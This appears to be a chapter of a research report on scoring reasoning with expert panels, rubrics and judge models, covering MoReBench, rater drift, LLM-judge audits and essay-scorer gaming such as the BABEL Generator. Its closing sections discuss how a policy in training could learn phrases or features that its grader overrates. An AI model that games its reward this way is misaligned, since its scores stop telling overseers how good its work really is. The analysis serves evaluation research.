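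Custers thinks gaming is a lesser problem than the principle behind the key, which he likens to the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. In his view, examiners should judge whether reasoning is defensible. But the panel never has to defend its answers, so a student who sides with the minority loses marks without learning why. He would keep the test for practice and drop it from examinations that decide whether a student passes.

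### Removing the questions that experts dispute

Tests of professional conduct also use expert keys, and their designers often remove disagreement among the experts. In a situational judgement test, candidates read about a workplace problem and rate possible responses. Soemantri, Findyartini and colleagues (2022) developed one for selecting medical students, described in *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia*. In one scenario, Budi learns that his classmate Mario, who comes from a remote island, cannot study because he has no laptop. Candidates rate six responses from very appropriate to very inappropriate, including lending Mario a laptop, reporting his problem to the teacher and leaving him to find his own solution.

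A panel of 102 staff, alumni and junior doctors, with 20 students, supplied the key. The designers kept an item only if at least 70 percent of the panel put it on the same side of the scale, appropriate or inappropriate. This removed 176 items, or 30 percent, and left 412. They later removed another 92 because students' scores on them had little relation to their total scores. The final test had an internal consistency of about .80.

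The 70 percent rule is sensible for choosing students, since it would be unfair to reject an applicant over a question that divides the faculty. But it changes what the test measures. Staff might well disagree about reporting Mario's problem, because the teacher could help him but Mario might want to keep it private. Weighing such conflicts is a large part of professional judgement, and items about them are the most likely to fail the rule. The remaining items test whether an applicant knows what most of the profession already accepts. Removing items that fit poorly with the total score narrows the test further and accounts for some of its consistency.

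The script concordance test goes less far, but its designers also want disagreement only within limits. Wan and colleagues discard or modify 20 to 30 percent of their questions because the experts' answers split into two groups, spread across the whole scale or include an outlier. They prefer answers that cluster around one rating. Duggan and Charlin judged only 436 of their initial 832 questions suitable and rejected the rest for several reasons, including expert disagreement. If surgeons thought the man's wish to stay at home weighed slightly against an operation and geriatricians thought it decisive, the examiners might keep the question. If one group thought it weighed against the operation and the other thought it irrelevant or even a reason to operate, they would probably discard the question.

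In step-level supervision, a key made from an expert panel's opinions can therefore score many uncertain steps, but it is least useful for the steps people dispute most. If a developer discards those steps, the policy trains only on the rest, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will handle an open dispute.

### MoReBench and its 23,018 criteria

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas in which people could defend more than one conclusion. Experts wrote criteria for the reasoning instead of a correct verdict. In some cases, a model advises a person, for example about whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model must act itself, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

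Most of the 53 experts held doctorates, and the rest had professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each case, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to the case and about a single point. Together they had to cover all the important considerations without overlapping. The expert gave each criterion a weight from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging one. A colleague then reviewed the list and could edit or add to it, and the research team checked the result. About 39 percent of the criteria concern whether the answer identifies a relevant consideration, 24 percent concern whether it explains how the considerations bear on each other, and the rest concern clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harm.

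An answer satisfies a criterion with a positive weight by making the point, and one with a negative weight by avoiding the fault. For the surgical advice, suppose the criteria are to discuss the man's wish to stay at home (+3), to mention a stent (+2), to suggest asking him again on a better day (+1) and not to present the operation as safe (−3). An answer that does everything except mention a stent earns 7 of the 9 points, or 78 percent. An empty answer earns 3 points, or 33 percent, because it doesn't present the operation as safe.

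A judge model marked the written reasoning of 14 language models, though for some commercial models only a summary of the reasoning was available. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm, 52.7 percent of those about identifying considerations and 47.9 percent of those about connecting them. The figure for harm may be high partly because prohibitions are easy to satisfy. Scores were almost uncorrelated with the models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. In most model families a smaller model beat the largest, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to satisfy a criterion. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

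Chiu and colleagues also tested the key by having experts write deliberately poor, middling and good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases. The scores separated the three levels. Other experts then wrote good answers that argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within the range expected by chance. This suggests that a rubric can reward careful moral reasoning without favouring one side.

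The same figures show that a good answer can leave out a lot. Philosophers who were trying to write excellent answers averaged 0.53 on criteria that other philosophers had listed as important. That means they satisfied about three-quarters of the weighted criteria if unsatisfied ones lose points, as in the paper's formula, or about half if they don't, as in its description.

Two experts agreed well on whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.75, but this only measures how consistently they applied the lists. Each list came from one author and a reviewer who had seen the draft, so it reflects fewer independent opinions than a script concordance panel of 15. It would be more informative to have two philosophers write lists separately for the same case and measure the overlap.

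In a companion set of 150 cases, the models had to reason within a named moral theory. They averaged 65.9 percent under Kant's duty ethics, 64.8 percent under Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0 percent under Aristotle's virtue ethics. Naming the theory turns part of an open dispute into a question about an agreed rule, because a grader can check whether an argument follows Bentham's theory even if nobody can settle whether the theory is right.

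### Did the models reason badly or choose other considerations?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the low scores result more from the task and the criteria than from the models. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might consider, while the models had written a single answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. Across their experiments, 13 models wrote their own rubrics for the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar also measured, on 100 cases, how much of the human rubrics the model-written ones contained.

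In that comparison, rubrics from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the human criteria by weight, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68.2 to 71.9 percent. The models had evidently left out many points they could list when asked. But four much smaller models, whose ordinary answers scored below 60 percent, covered 81.2 to 86.2 percent with their rubrics. If a model with three billion parameters can almost match the best ones, the comparison may mostly show that the standard considerations are easy to list. The judge model also checked only whether a list expressed the same underlying point, which is a looser requirement than using the point well in an argument.

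The models' rubrics also contained points that the human ones lacked. On 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, and over 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the human one. Much of the models' surplus concerns good practice in reasoning, such as presenting a dilemma fairly or connecting the argument to its conclusion. In the categories of consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a role, the totals are nearly equal, at 1,448 and 1,330. This suggests that models and philosophers choose somewhat differently from a large set of moral considerations, and gives little reason to think that the models identify twice as many.

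To study the effect of wording, Zhu and Lazar then paired human and model criteria that made roughly the same point, and scored the same answers against both. The answers met the human version 81.4 percent of the time and the model version 89.4 percent. Human criteria often added conditions, for instance that the answer should make a point "honestly" or explain its effect on the whole argument. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 44 percent of the human criteria broke this rule, and rewrote those criteria. After the rewriting, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

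The rise shows that scores depend heavily on how specific the criteria are, but not which version measures reasoning better. The rewriting may have removed arbitrary demands or the ones that distinguished a thoughtful answer from a routine one. The 13 models' scores moved closer together, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent, within a point of GPT-5.4. Scoring the experts' poor, middling and good answers with the rewritten criteria would help show which explanation is right. If the criteria no longer separated the three levels, they would have become too easy.

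So the original scores are weak evidence that models fail to recognise moral considerations. It is less certain whether models weigh them well. Zhu and Lazar think their results show some ability to do so, but accept that rubrics cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it. They also write that without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether 60 percent is a good score. Compared roughly with the experts' answers to 30 cases, a score well below 100 percent looks much less like failure.

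### When agreement with experts is evidence of good reasoning

For a question with a definite answer, a panel can be much more accurate than its members. If 15 experts each have a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly between two options, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this calculation in 1785. The result doesn't hold if the experts all learned the same mistake, which is why the Adelaide committee had to look up the evidence about lung scans. A developer can test a panel by including questions that have known answers but are new to the panel. If the experts do well on those, their agreement on similar questions deserves some trust.

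A surgeon who has watched hundreds of frail patients recover or die has had chances to correct her estimate of the risk in step 1, but far fewer to learn whether she was right about how much a year of life is worth to someone who may lose his home. A panel's success in predicting deaths is therefore no reason to trust its key for step 3.

When experts who know the same facts still disagree about step 3, counting their answers shows only which view is more common among them. The answers can still show the range of views that competent people defend. A scoring key can use that range to reject reasoning that almost no expert would accept, such as advice that ignores the man's wishes altogether, without ranking the remaining views.

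Even this modest use needs a fairly large panel. If one doctor in ten holds a respectable minority view, a randomly chosen panel of ten has a 35 percent chance of including none of them, and the view will then earn no credit in the key. With 15 experts, the chance is 21 percent.

Agreement with the panel is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it has been trained. A doctor who reaches the panel's answer by thinking about the patient has probably noticed some of the same things the panel did, but a policy trained on the key can reach that answer by learning what panels tend to say. Changing the facts of the case can help show whether the policy is reasoning about the patient. If the man's daughter withdraws her offer to live with him, sound advice may have to change, and the policy should be able to explain why.

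## Human and machine graders over time: severity, halo and drift

A panel of experts writes a scoring key once, but graders then apply a standard to thousands of answers over weeks or years, and what they count as good enough can change. Developers who score reasoning step by step often compare scores from different times, for example to see whether a policy has improved since last month. If the grader has become more lenient, the policy will seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

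### Drift in working scoring programmes

In 2008, markers of England's national curriculum tests began entering some of their marks online, which let supervisors check them as they worked. In the writing test for 14-year-olds, the checks used pupils' work that an expert panel had already marked. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, compares the markers' scores with the panel's. At the first check, new markers' scores for the shorter writing task averaged 0.9 of a mark below the panel's, and experienced markers' scores averaged 0.4 below. By the fifth check, new markers had become more lenient by half a mark and experienced markers by a quarter, which brought both groups closer to the panel. Most other changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

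These conditions were favourable, since the markers knew that supervisors were watching and that poor marking could cost them the job. The checks covered only small samples of work. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied the same test and found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate, but that individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time. An average can hide such variation. If half the markers become two marks more severe and the other half two marks more lenient, the average stays the same, but a pupil's mark depends more on who reads the script and when.

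Individual raters also changed during the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American pupils take for university credit. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters' accuracy changed. Others changed how they used the scale, as when a rater stops giving the highest and lowest marks.

The evidence over longer periods conflicts. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national writing paper from 2002 to 2014 and found that neither their severity nor their consistency was stable, so one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly. *Marking consistency over time*, a review from the English examination board AQA, cites a ten-year study by Lunz and O'Neill in which most judges stayed about as lenient as they had been, despite retraining.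 Such stability makes leniency easier to correct for statistically, but it also suggests that retraining won't remove it.

In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2015), Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey found that classroom observers' severity changed greatly in their first days of work and kept changing for almost two years. The observers' standards also grew further apart.

Drift matters less once a programme combines many marks. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the test-scoring company Measurement Inc., summarises research on American school tests. Essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final score by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Some of the shifts probably cancelled out, and a final score also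 draws on many questions, but neither reduces drift in the score for a single step of an argument.

The usual remedy is to mix anchor papers, whose proper marks supervisors already know, with the live ones, and to retrain or remove graders who mismark the anchors. When a question is reused in a later year, programmes often use trend scoring, in which the current raters re-score a set of answers from the earlier year (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). Since the answers haven't changed, a systematic difference in the marks must come from the scoring.

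Double marking reduces the effect of one marker's drift by averaging two markers' scores, but it doesn't reduce drift that both markers share. It also costs twice as much. Examination boards in England commonly rely on a single marker for essays, according to Walland and Benton (2026) in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*.

### Separating severity from quality

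A low mark may mean a weak essay or a severe marker. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which Linacre developed in 1989 from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates both at once. It treats each mark as a contest between the quality of the essay and everything that makes a high mark hard to get. For essay *n*, grader *j* and criterion *d*, the odds of receiving mark *k* instead of the mark below it are

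$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ the difficulty of moving up to that mark. Suppose an essay has θ = 1, and δ and τ are zero. Between two neighbouring marks, a lenient grader (α = −0.5) gives the higher one 82 percent of the time, and a severe grader (α = 0.5) gives it 62 percent of the time. Once the program has estimated these quantities from all the marks, it can calculate a fair average, which is the mark the essay would be expected to get from a grader of average severity.

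The calculation needs graders who have marked some of the same work. If a surgeon marks twenty pieces of advice and a geriatrician marks twenty others, a lower average from the surgeon could mean that he is more severe or that he had the worse twenty. A few pieces marked by both would link the two graders. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, examined whether linking readers through shared benchmark essays would make drift easier to detect.

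The model also predicts each mark, so it can flag graders whose marks are erratic or suspiciously regular. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, applied this check to 80 trained raters who had scored 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners, as a whole and on ten aspects. Only 12 raters stayed within the usual limits on all eleven scales. Keeping only those 12 raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, from .30 to .58 for the overall mark. Some of that improvement is circular, because dropping raters who depart from the common pattern will raise agreement even if one of them had noticed something the rest missed.

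A single severity estimate for each grader may be too simple. In a study of a German language test, Eckes found that raters differed strongly in severity and were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees. A rater can be strict about grammar and lenient about argument, so adjusting her total score for severity will not fix her score on either criterion.

The basic model also assumes that severity stays constant. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater *r* a separate severity β for each session *t*, and assumes that it starts from the last one:

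$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r)$$

The larger σ is, the more the rater's standard drifts. The assumption helps because severity usually changes gradually, so each session's marks also help estimate the rater's severity in neighbouring sessions.

Even so, the method measures graders only against each other or a fixed reference. If they all become stricter together, the data look the same as if the essays had got worse, unless they regrade some old essays. A fault that all graders share from the start is even harder to find. White (2025), in *What is in a Score?*, studied scores from lesson observations and concluded that rater error is largely systematic and that some of it doesn't show up in the usual analyses of agreement.

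### Twelve judge models and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, applies these methods to language models. Its twelve judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Eleven of them scored 1,400 essays from an American collection as well as the 977 Brazilian practice essays. The roughly 110,000 calls cost about $460. The author fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, though the evidence for this is a record the author controls.

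On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the human marks. Those marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so it is uncertain how severe any judge is by a proper human standard.

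The American essays allow a fairer comparison because two trained people marked each one. Their average severity differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent, depending on the set of essays. Eleven graders tend to span a wider range than two, but the judges' standard deviation, which allows for this, was also 8 to 15 times larger.

Correlation, the usual statistic, does not show any of this because it is unaffected by a constant difference between two sets of scores. Each judge's scores on the Brazilian essays correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56. By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B, at .50, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at .53, look interchangeable. On the American sets, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at .51 to .69, while the second trained rater correlated with the first at .62 to .77.

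When essays pass or fail at a fixed mark, a judge's severity can matter more than anything else. With the pass mark at 600, the most severe of the cheap judges failed 56 percent of all the essays when the human marks would have passed them. Estimating that judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and subtracting it cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent of essays then passed when they should have failed. Across all the judges, the same correction reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and ten human-marked essays were enough to achieve most of that reduction. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot remove.

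Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. Judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because an essay that was lucky with its first marker will tend to get a lower mark from any second one. The author therefore sorted the American essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. In two of the four sets, the judges still left a smaller gap between weak and strong essays than the human rater did. A third set showed no such effect, and in the fourth, made up of long narratives, the judges left a larger gap.

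Scoring an essay again makes the result more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of .80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Reliability here means only that the same judge would give the same score again. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. Measured against one trained human's marks, the best judge's typical error was smaller than a second trained human's on one set of essays and larger on three.

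The author expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people, but this prediction failed. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap reflected a difference of only .029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce .107. Smaller real differences may still exist, because the test could detect only those above about .11.

### When the provider changes the model

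A judge model that scores each essay in a fresh call isn't affected by fatigue or by the previous essay. But its provider can replace it with another model. In all five pairs of older and newer models in the audit, the average score on the Brazilian essays shifted by more than chance would explain.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
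| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its pupils' writing scores fall by 133 points even if the writing were no worse. A developer whose judge changed from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite during training would see a 125-point gain that didn't come from the policy. All of these models were older or cheaper than the strongest available by the end of 2026, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to newer models.

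Agreement with people changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, although the author had also predicted that it would stay level. Someone who monitored only agreement would therefore probably have noticed the larger shifts. Re-scoring the same essays with both versions is a more efficient way to detect drift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, and the smallest shift needed about 100.

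This is the same method as trend scoring, and it doesn't require a ground truth. A developer can keep fifty pieces of surgical advice, have the judge score step 3 of each one every month, and see whether the judge's standard has changed, even if nobody can say what the right score for step 3 would be. The developer cannot tell from these scores whether the new standard is better than the old one.

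Changing the rubric can have a similar effect. When the author reworded the instructions, about 95 percent of pairs of judges kept their order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 78 percent did in English, which was below the level the author had set in advance. Access to a judge can also end without warning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the author partway through the study, so the model has no scores for the American essays.

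### Halo in model scores

To look for a halo, the audit subtracts from each part score the value the Rasch model predicts from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then correlates the residuals. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument are correlated, some impression of the essay is probably affecting both scores.

The planned test compared judges scoring the five Brazilian criteria with trained people scoring the American ones. The judges' average correlation was .26 and the people's was .15, a difference just large enough to meet the condition set in advance. But the two groups had used different criteria on different essays. After a reviewer objected, the author had the judges score two of the American sets on the same criteria as the people, and this time the people had the higher correlations. On one set, the median judge had a correlation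 of .19, and the two human raters had .36 and .47. On the other, the median judge had .37, and the human raters had .53 and .59.

There is no credible evidence that these machine judges have more halo than trained people, but that doesn't mean they have less.

The same human raters' figures had been between 0 and .26 when the author analysed them without the judges, so the measure depends heavily on whose scores are included.

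Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Brazilian essays this way, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with drops for five of the six judges. Lai and colleagues had similarly found that human part scores were less alike when different raters gave them. However, separate calls also have separate random errors, which lower a correlation by themselves. Testing whether the new part scores describe the essays better would require reliable human part scores.

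### One mark or several

Other studies from 2026 directly compare judge models' whole and part scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open-weight models score nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. They measured agreement with human marks using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached .60 where it gave one overall mark, .41 where it scored three criteria and .32 where it scored six.

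Each figure comes from different writers and a different scale, so we can't conclude from them that models are worse at judging parts. The comparison of prompts is more direct because it uses the same essays. Giving the models the full rubric, instead of just the name of the quality and the scale, raised agreement on the overall mark for all five models but lowered it for all five on the essays with three criteria.

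Severity may explain much of this. Unlike a correlation, a weighted kappa falls when a judge is consistently harsh. With the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.39 of a point too harsh to almost neutral on the overall mark, but from 0.19 to 0.34 of a point too harsh on the three criteria. The detailed descriptions may have changed how strictly the models marked more than how well they told good work from bad. Kucia and colleagues also found that models were especially harsh on grammar and conventions, and that a small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this.

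Bannò and colleagues tested whether asking for a score on each aspect gains anything over asking for an overall score. They asked three models for both, using a separate call for each aspect, and correlated the scores with the fair averages from their 12 selected raters. In each cell below, the first figure is for the aspect score and the second for the overall score.

| Judge | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
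|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .85 / .93 | .81 / .92 | .34 / .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .75 / .74 | .77 / .76 | .46 / .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .81 / .76 | .82 / .77 | .55 / .72 |
| One human rater | .74 / .76 | .72 / .76 | .70 / .75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score was a better guide to an essay's logic than the score the model gave specifically for logic. For the other two models, the overall score was the better guide only for willingness to communicate, while the specific scores were slightly better for complexity and logic.

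The human reference probably contains some halo from its own raters. Its overall mark correlates with each of these three aspects at about .98 or more, and the raters were told to give the overall mark first. If so, a judge that separated logic from fluency would score lower against this reference for doing so.

A stricter test is whether a judge can find the aspects on which an essay is unusually weak or strong compared with the rest of it. Bannò and colleagues scored this from 0 to 100, on a measure where a judge that flags everything gets 12. GPT-4.1 averaged 34 on weaknesses and 32 on strengths, while a single human rater got 31 and 35. The average of two human raters beat all the models. People and models both did poorly at identifying an essay's relative strengths and weaknesses, which is the purpose of part scores.

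### Graders of single steps

Process reward models often grade mathematics, where errors are more clear-cut than in essays. Yet tests from 2026 show that these models give too much credit to wrong steps that look plausible. A robustness study from the same year found that step graders are unaffected by restyling but miss some broken logic.

Some of the leniency may come from hard labels like those of Wang's team, which mark a step as good if any continuation from it succeeds. If a model recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the mistake has a 34 percent chance of being labeled good with four continuations and an 81 percent chance with sixteen. A process reward model trained on such labels learns to give good scores to mistakes that a capable solver can recover from.

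Accuracy figures can hide the problem because most steps are correct. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a grader passes 95 percent of the right steps and half of the wrong ones. It is accurate on 90.5 percent of steps, only 0.5 points more than it would score by passing every step. Developers need to know how many of the wrong steps a grader catches, and especially how many of the convincing ones.

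Anchor papers and a constant correction won't help much when a grader is too generous only to wrong steps that read well. Raising the passing score can correct for a grader that is too generous to every step, but in this case it would also reject correct steps that read badly. In the surgical advice, the wrong figure, "about one in a hundred patients as frail as he is die within three months", has the same form as the true one and sounds just as informed, so a grader can catch it only by knowing the number or looking it up.

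Judge models that compare two answers usually write a critique before they choose, apparently justifying the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that these models often reach the right preference through a flawed critique, and the figures it quotes for individual models range from 26 to 44 percent. For instance, a judge might prefer the better of two pieces of surgical advice because it wrongly faults the other for leaving out the geriatric assessment.

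Luck explains much of this, because there are only two options. Suppose a judge writes a sound critique half the time, always chooses correctly when it does, and otherwise chooses at random. It will be right 75 percent of the time, and a third of its right choices will follow a bad critique. Such lucky answers are rare in mathematics, because a solver who reasons badly can reach many different wrong numbers.

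If a judge picks the better of two finished answers by luck, the choice is still correct. Step-level supervision also needs the judge's critique to be correct, because the critique identifies the faulty step. If a developer checks only the judge's preferences and then uses its critiques to label steps, any mistakes in the critiques will carry over into the labels, because a check on preferences cannot detect them.

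### From fixed answers to a policy in training

In every study in this section, graders scored existing work by writers who were not trying to please those particular graders. These studies measure a grader's errors on the sampled answers, but training changes the answers a model gives, so the grader's errors may change too.

It also changes which errors matter. When one judge scores all the rollouts for a problem, the judge's severity mostly cancels out, but the judge's preference for particular essays does not. The variance components in the audit don't show how much of that preference comes from features that a policy could learn to produce.

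Rare errors are the hardest to judge in advance. Suppose that one essay in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 200 undeserved points to its score. The phrase raises the average score by only 0.2 points, and a sample of 977 essays has a 38 percent chance of not containing it at all. An auditor would be right to ignore it. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a policy that happens to produce the phrase is likely to use it again. The phrase's frequency in the audit is therefore almost useless for predicting its frequency after a thousand updates.

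The auditor can repeat the exercise during training, using new answers from the policy marked by people. The old anchor papers will still show whether the judge has changed, but not whether the policy has found something that the judge overrates, because the anchors predate those answers.

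## What students do when they know the criteria

A policy that learns what its grader rewards is much like a student who has read the mark scheme. The science students at Nottingham might have gained marks by adding references they had not read, and other criteria can be gamed the same way. If a rubric rewards essays for considering objections, some students will think harder about the objections to their argument, and others will just add a sentence beginning "Some people may disagree".

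Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished a "trin" from a "prox". A trin is the intrinsic quality of interest, such as apt word choice. A prox is something countable that approximates it, such as the proportion of words that aren't on a list of common ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares the prox to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read but may have bought the books by the foot.

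### What the critics observed and what they argued

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepts that standardising writing tests makes scoring more reliable and schools easier to compare. She objects that standardised writing is not good writing, because good writing requires individual expression. Her objection is partly a claim about what writing is for. Someone who mainly wants pupils to write a clear letter of complaint could agree with her description of standardised writing and not object to it.

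In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) reports on a study of post-secondary education and training. He argues that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can dominate a course until "criteria compliance" replaces learning. Supporting that claim would require evidence that similar students learned more without the criteria. Students who follow a list of criteria closely may have given up on deeper study, or they may previously have had no idea what their teachers wanted.

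Sadler's objection in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) would hold even if no student ever saw the rubric. His evidence is a set of six anomalies that he explored in conversations with academics. For example, a marker may think an essay brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Some markers then adjust the part scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. The student gets back a completed rubric that did not determine the grade, and may work on improving the wrong thing. Sadler gives no counts, so his evidence shows that these things happen but not how often.

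The rest of his case is argument. Any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. He once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12, and he thinks some qualities cannot be put into words. He also thinks a weighted sum misses interactions between criteria. For example, elegant presentation should count for nothing in an essay that doesn't address the question, but a sum still adds points for it. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, since six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations.

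Sadler proposes a strict test for a set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find, create or adapt an outstanding work that fails to excel on some of them, or a poor work that is strong on all of them. The second condition matters more once students know the criteria, because they then have a reason to create poor work that is strong on every criterion.

Sadler's preference for holistic judgement is harder to defend. He assumes that each work has a "true" appraisal and concludes that holistic marking can come closer to it, because a judge who reads the whole can take more into account. But she can also take into account how hard-working she believes the student to be, which Sadler himself lists as a fault of holistic marking, along with growing leniency and the influence of the previous essay. He also concedes that no independent standard exists for checking either method. He would have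 students judge many pieces of work themselves, so that they learn to recognise quality without a list of criteria.

### Essays with the right features and no meaning

Automated scoring makes it easy to try writing a poor essay that scores well on every criterion. E-rater, a program from the testing company ETS, measures about a dozen features of an essay and weights them to best predict human scores. Longer and rarer words raise the vocabulary measures, while the measures of organisation and development depend on the number and length of the essay's sections. When students are simply trying to write well, such features correlate with quality closely enough to be useful.

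For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, language technology and related fields wrote essays that they expected e-rater, an automated essay scorer, to score too high or too low. The writers found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Some repeated whole paragraphs, and such essays received the top score of 6. According to the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers came within one point of each other on 92 percent of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65 percent. The essays were written to mislead e-rater, so these figures don't apply to ordinary essays. The researchers warned against using e-rater as the sole scorer in important examinations. In a later summary, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) say that newer versions flag such essays.

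To answer the possible objection that only experts can fool the software, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense. It took them four weekly meetings. They submitted its output to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use in graduate admissions. One essay that scored 6 contains the sentence "Portent, usually with admiration, will be consistent but not perilous to student."

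The scores in Perelman's *BABEL Generator* include 16 sixes, 18 fives and 4 fours, an average of 5.3 out of 6. Length seems to have mattered a great deal. The four essays that scored 4 were the only ones under 540 words, and every essay that scored 6 had at least 896. To reach that length, the team generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together.

Scoring the parts separately might not have exposed the nonsense. The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that another scoring product gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning".

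In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 nonsense essays and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater lowered the scores on some tasks but still scored the essays far too high. The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's measurements. It separated nonsense from genuine essays without error in a test on 41,260 essays. It flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, and human markers had given 89 of those the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

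They also point out that no candidate is likely to write like BABEL, and that on important examinations ETS sends an essay to more human markers when e-rater and the first human marker disagree widely. Perelman says e-rater supplies one of the two scores on each GRE essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) instead describes it as a check on the human score. In that role, it could not have given nonsense a high mark by itself.

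The detector's success helps explain why the trick worked. The nonsense essays did not overlap at all with the genuine ones on the measure of rare vocabulary. E-rater adds up weighted features, so it keeps giving credit for rarer words well beyond the range found in genuine essays. The detector only has to flag essays outside that range. A student who pads an essay moderately would stay inside it, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that sensible text with some nonsense mixed in would be harder to catch.

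But such a student might not gain much. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 percent of scores unchanged. Perelman replies that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that coaching schools can teach students to inflate length as well as vocabulary.

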